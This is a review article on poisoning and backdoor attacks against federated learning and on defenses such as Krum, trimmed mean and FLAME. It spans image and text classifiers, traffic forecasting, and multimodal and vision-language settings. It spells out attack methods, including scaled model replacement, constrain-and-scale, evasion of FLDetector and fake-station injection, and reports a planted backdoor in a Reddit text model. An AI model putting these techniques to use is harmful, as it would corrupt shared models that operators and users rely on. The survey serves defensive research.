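# Poisoning attacks and defenses in federated learning: how far they carry over from image and text classifiers to time-series, multimodal and vision-language models

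## How federated learning works and how it can be poisoned

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients. A client may be a phone, a hospital or a base station in a mobile network. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, and the server combines these client updates into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for phones, because people's photos and typed text are good training data but often too private to upload. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) report in *Back to the Drawing Board* that Google uses it to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard, Apple uses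 it for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk.

The server cannot see the clients' data or watch them train, so a dishonest client can send an update that corrupts the shared model, which is called poisoning. Researchers developed most of the known attacks and defenses for image and text classifiers. Federated learning now also trains models that forecast time series, combine data from several sensors, or relate images to text, and it is much less clear which attacks and defenses still work on these models.

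### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. In federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Each selected client $k$ makes several passes over its $n_k$ training examples, adjusting the parameters after every small batch, and returns its own version $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages these versions, giving more weight to clients with more data:

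$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the selected clients hold. If $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ is client $k$'s update, the same rule can be written as $w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k$, which shows each client's contribution. The server sends out the new parameters and the next round begins.

All clients in a round start from the same model because averaging the parameters of neural networks that started from different ones may not give a usable network. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of handwritten-digit classifiers, each trained on 600 examples. The average did better than either network in the pair when both had started from the same random parameters, but it did badly when they had started from different ones.

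Averaging limits each client's influence only if clients report their updates honestly, because a client can scale up its update to offset the averaging. Suppose three clients hold equal amounts of data and the model has a single parameter, currently at 2.0. Two honest clients send updates of +0.3 and −0.3. An attacker controls the third client and wants to move the parameter to 5.0. If the attacker sends +3.0, the average update is +1.0 and the parameter moves only to 3.0. If the attacker triples the update to +9.0, the average is +3.0 and the parameter moves to 5.0.

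Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, described this attack for full-sized networks. The attacker multiplies its update by $N/\eta$, where $N$ is the total number of participants and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which sets how far each round moves the shared model. With three clients and plain averaging, the factor is 3; in their image and text experiments, it was 100. The attack works best late in training, when honest updates nearly cancel out, as the +0.3 and −0.3 do above. It is also conspicuous, because an update of +9.0 is thirty times the size of an honest one. A server that inspects updates can shrink or discard it.

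How easily the server can spot such an update depends on how much honest clients differ from one another. Real clients' data is non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), so one client's data doesn't look like a random sample of everyone's. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways in which clients' data can differ: labels, features, quality and quantity. A large hospital, for instance, has more patients than a small one, misdiagnoses fewer of them, and may see a different mix of diseases. Experimenters mostly simulate the label differences. They draw each client's share of every class from a Dirichlet distribution, whose single parameter sets how uneven the shares are.

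This heterogeneity helps the attacker. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) argue that non-IID data amplifies the risk of poisoning because an adversary can exploit skewed local updates. A server that rejects outliers will also reject honest clients with unusual data, but tolerating outliers leaves room for a malicious update of similar size. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 15 attacks and 17 defenses in *SoK*. Several defenses kept average accuracy under model poisoning at about 80% or more when data was evenly distributed across clients. Only one did so when labels were skewed, and it requires the server to hold its own clean dataset. Both datasets were small-image classification tasks (MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs), so the result covers only label skew in that kind of task. Forecasting clients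 have no class labels to skew but differ in the level and rhythm of their series, and the benchmark does not measure how much those differences help an attacker avoid detection.

### Kinds of poisoning

An attacker can interfere at two points. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples or their labels but leaves the training procedure unchanged. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself or the procedure that produces it, as the third client did above. Model poisoning is stronger because the attacker can send any update, not only those that training on some dataset would produce. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, model poisoning with 1% of the clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%.

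Attacks also differ in their aim. The attacker may try to make the model worse on all inputs, which is called an untargeted attack, or to cause specific errors, which is called a targeted attack. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of clients that relabel their handwritten 1s as 7s so that the shared model learns to confuse the two digits.

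A backdoor is a targeted attack whose error appears only when the input carries a trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained image classifiers to label cars as birds if the car was green, had racing stripes, or stood in front of a striped wall. They also used a fixed pattern of pixels as a trigger, which the attacker has to add to each image at the time of use. The green-car trigger requires no tampering at that stage because green cars already appear in ordinary images. In either case, the model behaves normally on other inputs, so an operator who checks only its overall accuracy will find nothing wrong.

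### What the attacker controls and knows

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers at a client, at the server, and outside the system, where they might intercept messages or query the finished model. Work on poisoning mostly assumes that the attacker is at a client. The usual attacker, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues define it, controls the data, training procedure and settings of one or more clients, as well as the parameters they submit. It can change its behavior from round to round, but it does not control the server's aggregation rule or what honest clients do.

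Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary more. In *XFED* (2026), an untargeted attack, the attacker has only its own data, its own training code and the shared models it receives. In other attacks, the attacker needs to read the honest clients' updates before composing its own. Chen and colleagues call this impractical, partly because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss the deadline for sending its update.

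The sharpest disagreement is over how many clients an attacker can control. Papers on untargeted attacks have commonly assumed that 20–50% of clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that for an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations, even 25% would mean 250 million phones. They estimate that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device's software. Chen and colleagues treat 1–10% as practical, which is still ten to a thousand times higher than those limits. But they insist that the server select clients at random, and this alone weakens many published attacks. If the server draws 10 of 100 clients per round, an attacker who needs four malicious clients in a round must control about 71 of the 100 to be 99% certain of getting them.

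These ceilings apply to systems with thousands or millions of devices. In a federation of twenty hospitals, one dishonest member is already 5% of the clients, so the high percentages in the literature are more plausible there. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue, however, that model poisoning is unlikely in organizations of this kind because they are bound by contract and maintain their software professionally. They also assume that the operator can keep out fake clients. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*. Their attacker adds fake base stations to the network without having to break into anything. An experiment with 20% malicious clients can therefore be realistic for one system and unrealistic for another, depending on who may join.

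Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that ensures the server receives only the sum of the clients' updates. This protects the clients' privacy but also rules out any defense that compares individual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed that secure aggregation was in use, but Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the industrial platforms they surveyed do not use it. Only three of the 14 industrial and academic platforms in their survey offered any aggregation rule designed to resist poisoning.

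### Measuring the damage

Researchers measure attacks on classifiers mainly by clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. An untargeted attack is more successful the more it lowers clean accuracy. A good backdoor has a high attack success rate and leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

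Attack success rate and clean accuracy both need careful interpretation. A failed attack does not always score zero. When the pixel-pattern backdoor failed in one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, the success rate was still 10%, because a tenth of the images already belonged to the target class, birds. The success rate can also swing from round to round, so a figure from the final round may be luck. Chen and colleagues average it over the last tenth of training and report its spread. One backdoor attack they tested reached a high success rate on a table of purchase records, but clean accuracy collapsed at the same setting, which any operator would notice.

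Forecasters need other measures, because they output quantities. If $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the forecast and $m$ the number of forecasts, the mean absolute error (MAE) and mean squared error (MSE) are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

Mean squared error (MSE) gives large errors more weight than mean absolute error (MAE) does, because it squares each error. Four forecasts that are each off by 1 have an MAE of 1 and an MSE of 1. If three are perfect and the fourth is off by 4, the MAE is still 1 but the MSE is 4. An attack that causes rare, huge errors will therefore look worse in MSE than in MAE.

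Forecast error alone does not show whether a poisoning attack has succeeded, because even a clean model's forecasts have some error, whereas a classifier's label is either right or wrong. Suppose poisoning raises the mean absolute error (MAE) of a traffic forecast from 10 to 13 megabytes per interval. This may hardly matter to an operator that keeps 20 megabytes of capacity in reserve, but it may mean dropped connections for one with no reserve. The importance of the increase also depends on how well a crude method would do, such as repeating yesterday's value. Accuracy can be judged against 100% and the level of guessing, but forecast error has a minimum of zero and no maximum, and its size depends on the units of the data. Researchers can report the ratio of the poisoned error to the clean one. For a targeted attack, they can count the forecasts that fall within some tolerance of the attacker's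 target, but the success rate then depends on the tolerance they chose, so a 90% success rate against a forecaster is not directly comparable to 90% against a classifier.

### Three settings beyond image and text classifiers

In forecasting, a model predicts future values of a series from past ones. In Zhang and colleagues' study, base stations predict their traffic in the next time interval from the most recent intervals and from earlier points in the daily cycle, and training minimizes the squared error. Each station sends the server all the weights of its local model, so the averaging works as in the three-client example. The data differ because the correct answer is a later part of the same series, so there is no separate label to flip. An attacker can push the forecast up or down by any amount.

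Models that use several sensors take in more than one modality, such as acceleration from a wristband and radar. Each modality typically has its own encoder, a network that turns the input into an embedding (a vector that represents it), and another part of the model combines the embeddings. Clients may share all the weights, but in some designs they share class averages instead. Each client sends the mean embedding of its examples for every class, such as "walking" or "falling", and the server averages these means across clients. A dishonest client can then send a false mean for a class without changing any weights. It can also corrupt the data from only one sensor.

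Vision-language models relate images to text, either by matching the two or by generating text about an image. They are usually so large that clients keep the pretrained model frozen and train a small addition. In prompt learning, clients train and send only a few input vectors, called the prompt. With LoRA, they train and send two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, for each weight matrix $W$ they adapt, and the model uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, a client sends 16,000 numbers instead of a million. If the server averages the $A$s and the $B$s separately, the product of the averages generally differs from the average of the products, and a malicious client that triples both of its matrices multiplies its own product by nine.

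Attack results do not always seem to carry over to other types of data. Chen and colleagues ran six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data, with realistic client selection and no defense. Several attacks kept high success rates on images and text, but on one of the tabular datasets, three of the six had far lower success rates at every share of malicious clients. None of the datasets involved forecasting, several sensors or a vision-language model. Transfer to each of those settings raises three questions. Does an attack that works on classifiers still work when the output is a number, or when the attacker can alter only a prompt? Does a defense that detects bad updates containing millions of weights still detect them when each update contains only a few class averages? Does the setting give the attacker something to exploit that an image or text classifier lacks, such as a second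 sensor or a link between pictures and words?

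## What standard attacks and defenses achieve on image and text classifiers

Results on image and text classifiers are the baseline for judging whether an attack or defense transfers. These results vary a good deal between experiments, depending on how many clients the attacker controls, how often those clients take part, and whether the attacker wants to ruin the model or plant a backdoor in it.

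### The main attacks

The simplest attacks take almost no skill. In label flipping, malicious clients change the labels on their training data. They may relabel one class as another (1s as 7s, for example), pick labels at random, or reverse the order of the labels (0 becomes 9, 1 becomes 8, and so on). In a random-update attack, the client skips training and draws each number in its update from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A wider distribution does more damage. In sign flipping, the client computes an honest update but reverses the sign of every number before sending it.

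More careful untargeted attacks keep the malicious update within the range of honest ones. In the Min-Max attack, the attacker starts from the average honest update and pushes it in a harmful direction, stopping before it is farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In the Trim attack, the attacker moves each parameter opposite to the direction honest clients move it, by an amount chosen to get past median and trimmed-mean aggregation.

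For backdoors, the basic method is model replacement, the scaling attack from the three-client example. Since a scaled update is conspicuous, Bagdasaryan and colleagues also designed a version called constrain-and-scale. The attacker trains its model to minimize

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{ano}}$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ measures errors on clean and triggered examples and $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures how unusual the model looks, for instance by its distance from the shared model. A smaller $\alpha$ puts more weight on stealth. The attacker then scales up the result before sending it.

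In projected gradient descent, the attacker keeps its model within a set distance of the shared model by pulling it back whenever training carries it further. The update therefore passes any size limit at least as large as that distance. Attackers have combined this with edge-case backdoors, which use rare inputs, such as digits from historical handwriting, instead of an added pattern.

Several attackers can also split a trigger among themselves. Each trains on one piece, such as a short bar of pixels, and they later put all the pieces together on one image. Two newer attacks, A3FL and IBA, optimize the trigger against the current shared model instead of fixing it in advance.

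### The main defenses and their premises

Most defenses replace the average of the clients' updates with an aggregate that a few extreme updates cannot move far. Suppose five clients send updates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 8.9 for a single parameter, and the client that sent 8.9 is malicious. The average is 2.0, but the median is 0.3. The trimmed mean drops the $c$ largest and $c$ smallest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.33 for $c = 1$. When a model has many parameters, the server applies the median or the trimmed mean to each one separately.

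Krum compares whole updates. If $f$ of the $n$ clients may be malicious, the server gives each update $g_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $g_i$. The server keeps only the update with the lowest score. With $f = 1$ in the example, each update has two neighbors. The server picks 0.2, which scores 0.02, while 8.9 scores about 145. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates and so wastes less honest training.

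RFA uses the geometric median, the vector $v$ that minimizes the total distance $\sum_i \lVert v - g_i \rVert$ to all updates. The ordinary average minimizes the sum of squared distances, so a distant update shifts it much more. Norm bounding, also known as norm clipping, keeps every update but limits its length to $M$ by replacing $g_i$ with $g_i / \max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / M)$. With $M = 0.5$, the update of 8.9 shrinks to 0.5 and the average falls from 2.0 to 0.32.

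Three other defenses rely on the directions of updates. FoolsGold adds up each client's past updates and gives less weight to clients whose totals point in similar directions, because attackers who share a goal may resemble one another more than honest clients do. FLAME clusters the updates by direction, discards those outside the main cluster, clips the rest to the median length and adds Gaussian noise to weaken any remaining backdoor. Robust learning rate compares the signs of clients' changes to each parameter and reverses the step for that parameter if too few clients agree.

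The last two defenses compare each update with a reference. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset of its own to produce an update $g_0$. It rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them with weights

$$S_i = \max(0, \cos(g_i, g_0))$$

so a client whose update points away from the server's has no influence. In FLDetector, the server predicts each client's update from the previous one:

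$$\hat{g}_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + H^t (w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $H^t$ is an estimate, based on earlier rounds, of how updates change as the model's parameters change. The server compares predicted and actual updates over several rounds, groups the clients by prediction error, and removes the group with the larger errors.

| Defense | What the server does | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
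| Krum, Multi-Krum | Keeps the updates closest to their neighbors | Honest updates lie close together; $n > 2f + 2$; the server knows $f$ |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | Honest values lie close together; attackers are a minority |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the extremes of each parameter, averages the rest | As for the median; $c$ is at least the number of attackers |
| RFA | Takes the geometric median | Honest updates lie close together; attackers are a minority |
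| Norm bounding | Shrinks long updates to length $M$ | A malicious update must be long to do harm |
| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to clients with similar histories | Attackers resemble each other and honest clients do not |
| FLAME | Clusters by direction, clips, adds noise | Most clients are honest and their updates point in similar directions |
| FLTrust | Weights updates by agreement with its own | The server holds clean data similar to the clients' |
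| FLDetector | Removes clients whose updates it cannot predict | Honest updates change predictably; clients take part often |
| Robust learning rate | Reverses steps on which too few clients agree | Honest clients mostly agree on the direction of each parameter |

Some of these premises conflict. Krum works best when honest clients are alike, whereas FoolsGold works best when they differ. A server also cannot assume that attackers coordinate and therefore resemble each other. The attackers in *XFED* exchange no information, and the attack still evaded eight defenses.

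### Scores on images and text

In their 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST and a larger one, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Some of the crudest attacks did the most harm. Random Gaussian updates cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 50.3%, averaged over all defenses. Among targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, a fixed pixel trigger succeeded 74.2% of the time, while label flipping succeeded only 9.1% of the time.

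A defense that stops backdoors may do little against untargeted attacks. Krum cut the average success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 from 57.9% under plain averaging to 9.0%. Under untargeted attacks on MNIST, however, its accuracy averaged only 58.4%, below the 62.4% under plain averaging. FLTrust kept average accuracy at 92.0% in the same MNIST tests, but targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 had an average success rate of 46.3% against it. These averages combine results from even and skewed data and from two training algorithms, so they hide some large differences between settings.

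*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors under stricter conditions. The attacker controls 10% of the clients, the server picks clients at random, and the attack starts only after the model has converged. The CIFAR-10 tests used 100 clients, with ten per round. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Aggregation rule | Fixed trigger, repeated attack | Fixed trigger, single scaled attack | Optimized trigger (IBA), repeated attack |
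|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Median | 59.5 | 49.8 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 0.8 | 100 |
| RFA | 81.0 | 23.3 | 100 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 75.8 | 100 |
| Norm bounding | 48.9 | 0.0 | 100 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 0.0 | 60.8 |

The trimmed mean stops a single scaled attack almost completely but fails against an attacker who poisons over many rounds without scaling. Dao and colleagues explain that light poisoning produces updates that barely differ from honest ones, so there is nothing extreme to cut. That explains why trimming doesn't help, but not why it does worse than plain averaging. Krum, by contrast, fails against scaled updates because it favors updates that are close to each other, and the scaled ones are, even though they are far from the honest ones. FoolsGold may fail because the attackers in this test hold different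 data and, on average, only about one of them takes part in each round.

Robust learning rate appears to be the best of the eight defenses, but its scores overstate how well it works. The repeated fixed-trigger attack still reached a 100% success rate in some rounds. A model trained from scratch with this rule and no attacker reached only 27.9% accuracy, against 74.8% with plain averaging, so a backdoor's failure in such a model is weak evidence that the defense works.

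The IBA column calls for similar caution because optimized triggers made the model misclassify up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any poisoning. These triggers exploit features the model has already learned, so no aggregation rule can remove that part of the success rate.

The benchmarks also disagree about individual defenses. Against a repeated fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 84.2% under FLAME. Only 4.1% of the updates FLAME rejected were malicious, a smaller share than random rejection would have produced, since at least one of the ten updates in each of those rounds was malicious. *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reports a success rate of 27.7% under FLAME in another CIFAR-10 experiment. Both teams sampled ten of 100 clients per round and started from a trained model. But Lian, Zeng and Wang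 used four attackers and put triggers on five of every 64 training images, whereas Dao and colleagues used ten attackers and put triggers on 20 of every 64. FLAME may cope with light poisoning but not heavy poisoning.

There is much less evidence on text. Dao and colleagues ran model replacement on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets by 660,120 users, and on Reddit comments by 83,293 users. On Reddit, the backdoored model completed "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious". Both attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time and stayed at that level for 200 rounds after the attacker stopped. The main comparison of defenses in *BackFed* uses only images, so it does not show which defenses would have prevented these attacks.

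### Does splitting the trigger help?

Lian and colleagues argue that an unfair comparison has led many researchers to treat split triggers as stronger and stealthier than whole ones. It sets four attackers with one piece of the trigger each against a single attacker with the whole trigger. They reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found none that gave the whole trigger to the same number of attackers.

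They then ran that comparison themselves, in 875 training runs on images. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every configuration, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. After they tuned both versions equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed that rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points. They also repeated the original experiment, in which attackers send scaled updates one after another. A single attacker that sent four such updates came within 6.1 points of four attackers with the whole trigger, so the number of poisoned updates explains most of the reported advantage.

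How long a split trigger lasts also depends on where its pieces are placed. In the usual layout, with the pieces a few pixels apart, the split trigger faded faster than the whole one on CIFAR-10. With the pieces in the four corners of the image, the split trigger was 16.6 points ahead after 100 rounds without attackers. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece typically had 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. A defender who tests only the full trigger can therefore miss a piece that still works on its own.

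*BackFed* also casts doubt on the split-trigger attack. With random client selection and plain averaging, split triggers succeeded 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for a fixed trigger. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from 3,550 writers, the rates were 0.2% and 65.2%. Dao and colleagues attribute the gap to random selection rarely bringing all the pieces of the trigger into the same round.

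### Why published defenses look better than they are

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defenses and found that the usual tests are too easy. About 30% of the papers relied on MNIST alone, about half used data distributed evenly across clients, and about 40% used simple attacks such as random noise or label flipping. Only 24% considered federations of thousands of devices or more, and 4% reported results for individual clients.

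Changing only the dataset can reverse a conclusion about an attack or defense. With 20% of clients malicious, an untargeted attack on the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST but by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. FLDetector found every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, but none on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the greater heterogeneity of FEMNIST, where each client is a different writer. They also defeated FLDetector with an attacker that computes the server's prediction and adds only a small, carefully sized deviation.

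Skewed labels weaken the trimmed mean in the same way. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59% as the labels became more skewed, and a stronger attack reduced it to 51%. Without an attack, the same increase in skew lowered accuracy by only about two points. Most of the loss therefore came from the skew making malicious updates harder to tell from honest ones.

Khan and colleagues regard noise and sign flipping as naive attacks, but both were among the most damaging in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Such crude attacks do well on average because several defenses have no protection against large disturbances. Testing a defense against them reveals little about how it would fare against an attacker who knows its rule, so a convincing test needs both crude attacks and attacks tailored to the defense.

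Tests with a large share of malicious users can also exaggerate the danger. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, with 50 users per round. An untargeted attack did serious damage when 20% of the users were malicious, but none when fewer than 5% were, even under plain averaging. The server may therefore need no special aggregation rule against untargeted attacks on a very large federation. However, this result covers only one task and one type of attack, and the persistent text backdoors in *BackFed* are a reason not to extend it to targeted attacks.

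### Old rules with added updates

Researchers have mostly responded to broken defenses by inventing new ones. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, argue that the old rules are good enough if the server first makes the updates more alike. ("Byzantine" is the technical term for participants that may behave arbitrarily.) In their method, FoundationFL, the server records the largest and smallest value that any client sent for each parameter. These values form two extreme vectors, $g_{\max}$ and $g_{\min}$. Each client then gets the score

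$$s_i = \min(\lVert g_i - g_{\max} \rVert, \lVert g_i - g_{\min} \rVert)$$

The server takes the update with the highest score, the one farthest from both extremes, and adds copies of it to the pool. By default, it adds one copy for every two clients. It then applies the ordinary median or trimmed mean to the enlarged pool.

The gains are large. The following error rates are for the trimmed mean under the Trim attack, with 20% of clients malicious:

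| Dataset | Clients | Plain averaging, no attack | Trimmed mean, attack | FoundationFL with trimmed mean, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 5% | 27% | 5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100 | 18% | 47% | 19% |
| HAR (smartphone sensors) | 30 | 5% | 26% | 8% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 40 | 17% | 47% | 21% |

With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the server adds 50 copies of the update it chose. Copying an honest update lowers the malicious share of the pool from 20% to 13%, but copying a malicious one raises it to 47%. When Fang and colleagues let the server use the chosen update alone, the error rate on MNIST reached 91% under two of the seven attacks. This suggests that the server sometimes chose a malicious update and that, in the full defense, the median or trimmed mean limited the damage.

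The method's mathematical guarantee is also weaker than one would expect from its scores. The proof assumes that the server generates the added updates from clean data, which the server does not have in practice. It also requires a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point), and neural networks do not have one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in practice and rely on experiments with neural networks where the proof does not apply. So the case for keeping the old rules rests on those experiments, most of which use images.

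### How little of the evidence lies outside images and text

These five works use 12 distinct datasets between them: seven of images, three of text, one of shopping records and one of smartphone sensor data.

| Work | Image datasets | Text datasets | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dao and colleagues | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Lian and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Khan and colleagues | 4 | 1 | 0 |
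| Fang and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The smartphone dataset, HAR, comes closest to the settings beyond images and text. It covers 30 people, each treated as one client. On this data, a scaled backdoor succeeded 91% of the time under plain averaging but only 2% under the median or the trimmed mean, much as the trimmed mean stopped a single scaled attack on CIFAR-10. But the model is only a logistic regression, and it assigns each example to one of six activities using a list of 561 features rather than a time series. None of the 12 datasets involves forecasting or a vision-language model.

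## Corrupting forecasts with poisoned data and updates

Forecasting has no class labels to flip, so an attacker who poisons a forecaster can choose any false value. Targeted attacks on time series can aim for extreme values or a steady push in one direction, according to *LOGSAFE* (2024). *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) pointed out that researchers had studied poisoning mostly for classification, even though regression (predicting a quantity) helps set medication doses and manage power supplies.

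Poisoning attacks are stronger when the attacker can choose the number a model is trained to predict. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) poisoned linear regression models trained without federated learning. They first used an attack designed for classifiers, which fixes the label of each poisoned example and searches for the most harmful input. Their own attack also searches for the most harmful target value, and they report that it produced a mean squared error 6.83 times as high as the classifier attack did.

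Poisoned targets also affect classifiers and forecasters differently. Suppose a classifier sees ten near-identical images of a 1, and an attacker relabels three of them as 7s. A well-trained classifier still gives 1 the higher probability and outputs 1. Now suppose a forecaster sees ten near-identical histories, each followed by the value 10, and the attacker changes three of those values to 20. A model that minimizes squared error learns the average, so its forecast rises to 13 even though the attacker changed only a minority of the values. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for backdoors in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*: under squared error, the forecast after a trigger shifts by the average change the attacker made to the targets following it.

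### One altered value in many training windows

Forecasting models usually learn from overlapping windows of a single series, so one false value can reach many training examples. For example, a model that predicts each hourly reading from the previous three gets six training examples from the series 20, 22, 25, 24, 21, 19, 20, 23 and 26. If an attacker changes the fifth reading from 21 to 40, the false value appears in four of the six, once as the target and three times as an input.

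| Window | History | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 22, 25 | 24 |
| 2 | 22, 25, 24 | **40** |
| 3 | 25, 24, **40** | 19 |
| 4 | 24, **40**, 19 | 20 |
| 5 | **40**, 19, 20 | 23 |
| 6 | 19, 20, 23 | 26 |

The false reading appears in four of the six windows, once as the target and three times as part of the history. Obioma and colleagues note that, in general, an altered stretch of $k$ values affects $L + H + k - 1$ windows, where $L$ is the length of the history and $H$ is the number of values the model predicts. If $L$ and $H$ are both 12, a single false value appears in 24 windows, whereas an altered photograph is only one training example.

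Overlap between windows helps an attacker who can change only the recorded series, for instance by tampering with a sensor. Backdoor attacks on forecasters, such as BackTime, work this way. Overlap may also make poisoned examples harder to find. In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 backdoor defenses from classification to forecasting, again with centralized training. Defenses that look for unusual training losses failed because, within a few passes over the data, losses on poisoned windows resembled those on clean ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that continuous targets and overlapping windows are the cause.

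A malicious client in federated learning has more freedom because it runs its own training code. It can change every target and leave the histories alone, or the reverse, without altering the series itself. In the three federated studies that follow, one attacker changes only updates, another only targets, and the third only histories. None of the studies measures how much overlapping windows add to the damage.

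### Fake base stations in Milan

The wireless traffic study by Zhang and colleagues uses Telecom Italia records that divide Milan into 10,000 squares, each about 235 meters wide and served by one base station. The experiments use internet traffic from 100 stations, and the attacker adds fake stations until they make up 20% of the total. The attacker knows the initial and current shared models, but not the honest stations' data, their updates or the server's aggregation rule.

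Despite its name, fake traffic injection requires no traffic data. If $w_t$ is the current shared model and $\hat{w}$ the initial one, each fake station sends the model

$$w_{\text{fake}} = \eta \hat{w} + (1-\eta) w_t = w_t + \eta(\hat{w} - w_t)$$

This pulls the shared model back toward and past its untrained state. If a parameter started at 0 and has reached 2, a fake station with $\eta = 10$ sends −18. Before sending, the attacker runs a short search that raises $\eta$ whenever the fake model has moved farther from the current one. A larger $\eta$ always moves it farther, so $\eta$ rises from 10 toward 20 and the fake value ends up near −38.

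Zhang and colleagues compared this attack with several others. The Trim attack, random updates and MPAF all come from general work on federated learning, mostly tested on classifiers. MPAF also uses fake clients that pull toward the initial model, but with a much larger scaling factor. Zheng and Li's attack, designed for traffic prediction, reverses earlier updates and adjusts the result to increase forecast error. The table gives mean absolute errors, which Zhang and colleagues cap at 100, so "100+" means the forecasts had become useless.

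| Aggregation rule | No attack | Trim attack | Random | MPAF | Zheng and Li | Fake traffic injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.211 | 100+ | 100+ | 100+ | 0.698 | 100+ |
| Median | 0.211 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.211 | 0.217 | 100+ |
| Trimmed mean | 0.211 | 0.212 | 0.211 | 0.212 | 0.239 | 100+ |
| Krum | 0.221 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 100+ | 0.225 | 100+ |
| FLTrust | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.240 | 100+ | 3.182 | 100+ |
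| GLID | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.212 | 72.4 |

Under plain averaging, Zheng and Li's attack roughly tripled the error, and the borrowed attacks did far more damage. Under the median and the trimmed mean, Zheng and Li's attack did slightly more damage than the borrowed ones, but it raised the error by only 3% under the median and 13% under the trimmed mean. Fake traffic injection beat every rule in the table, but its formula contains only model parameters and would apply just as well to a classifier, so its success is not evidence that forecasting models need specially designed attacks.

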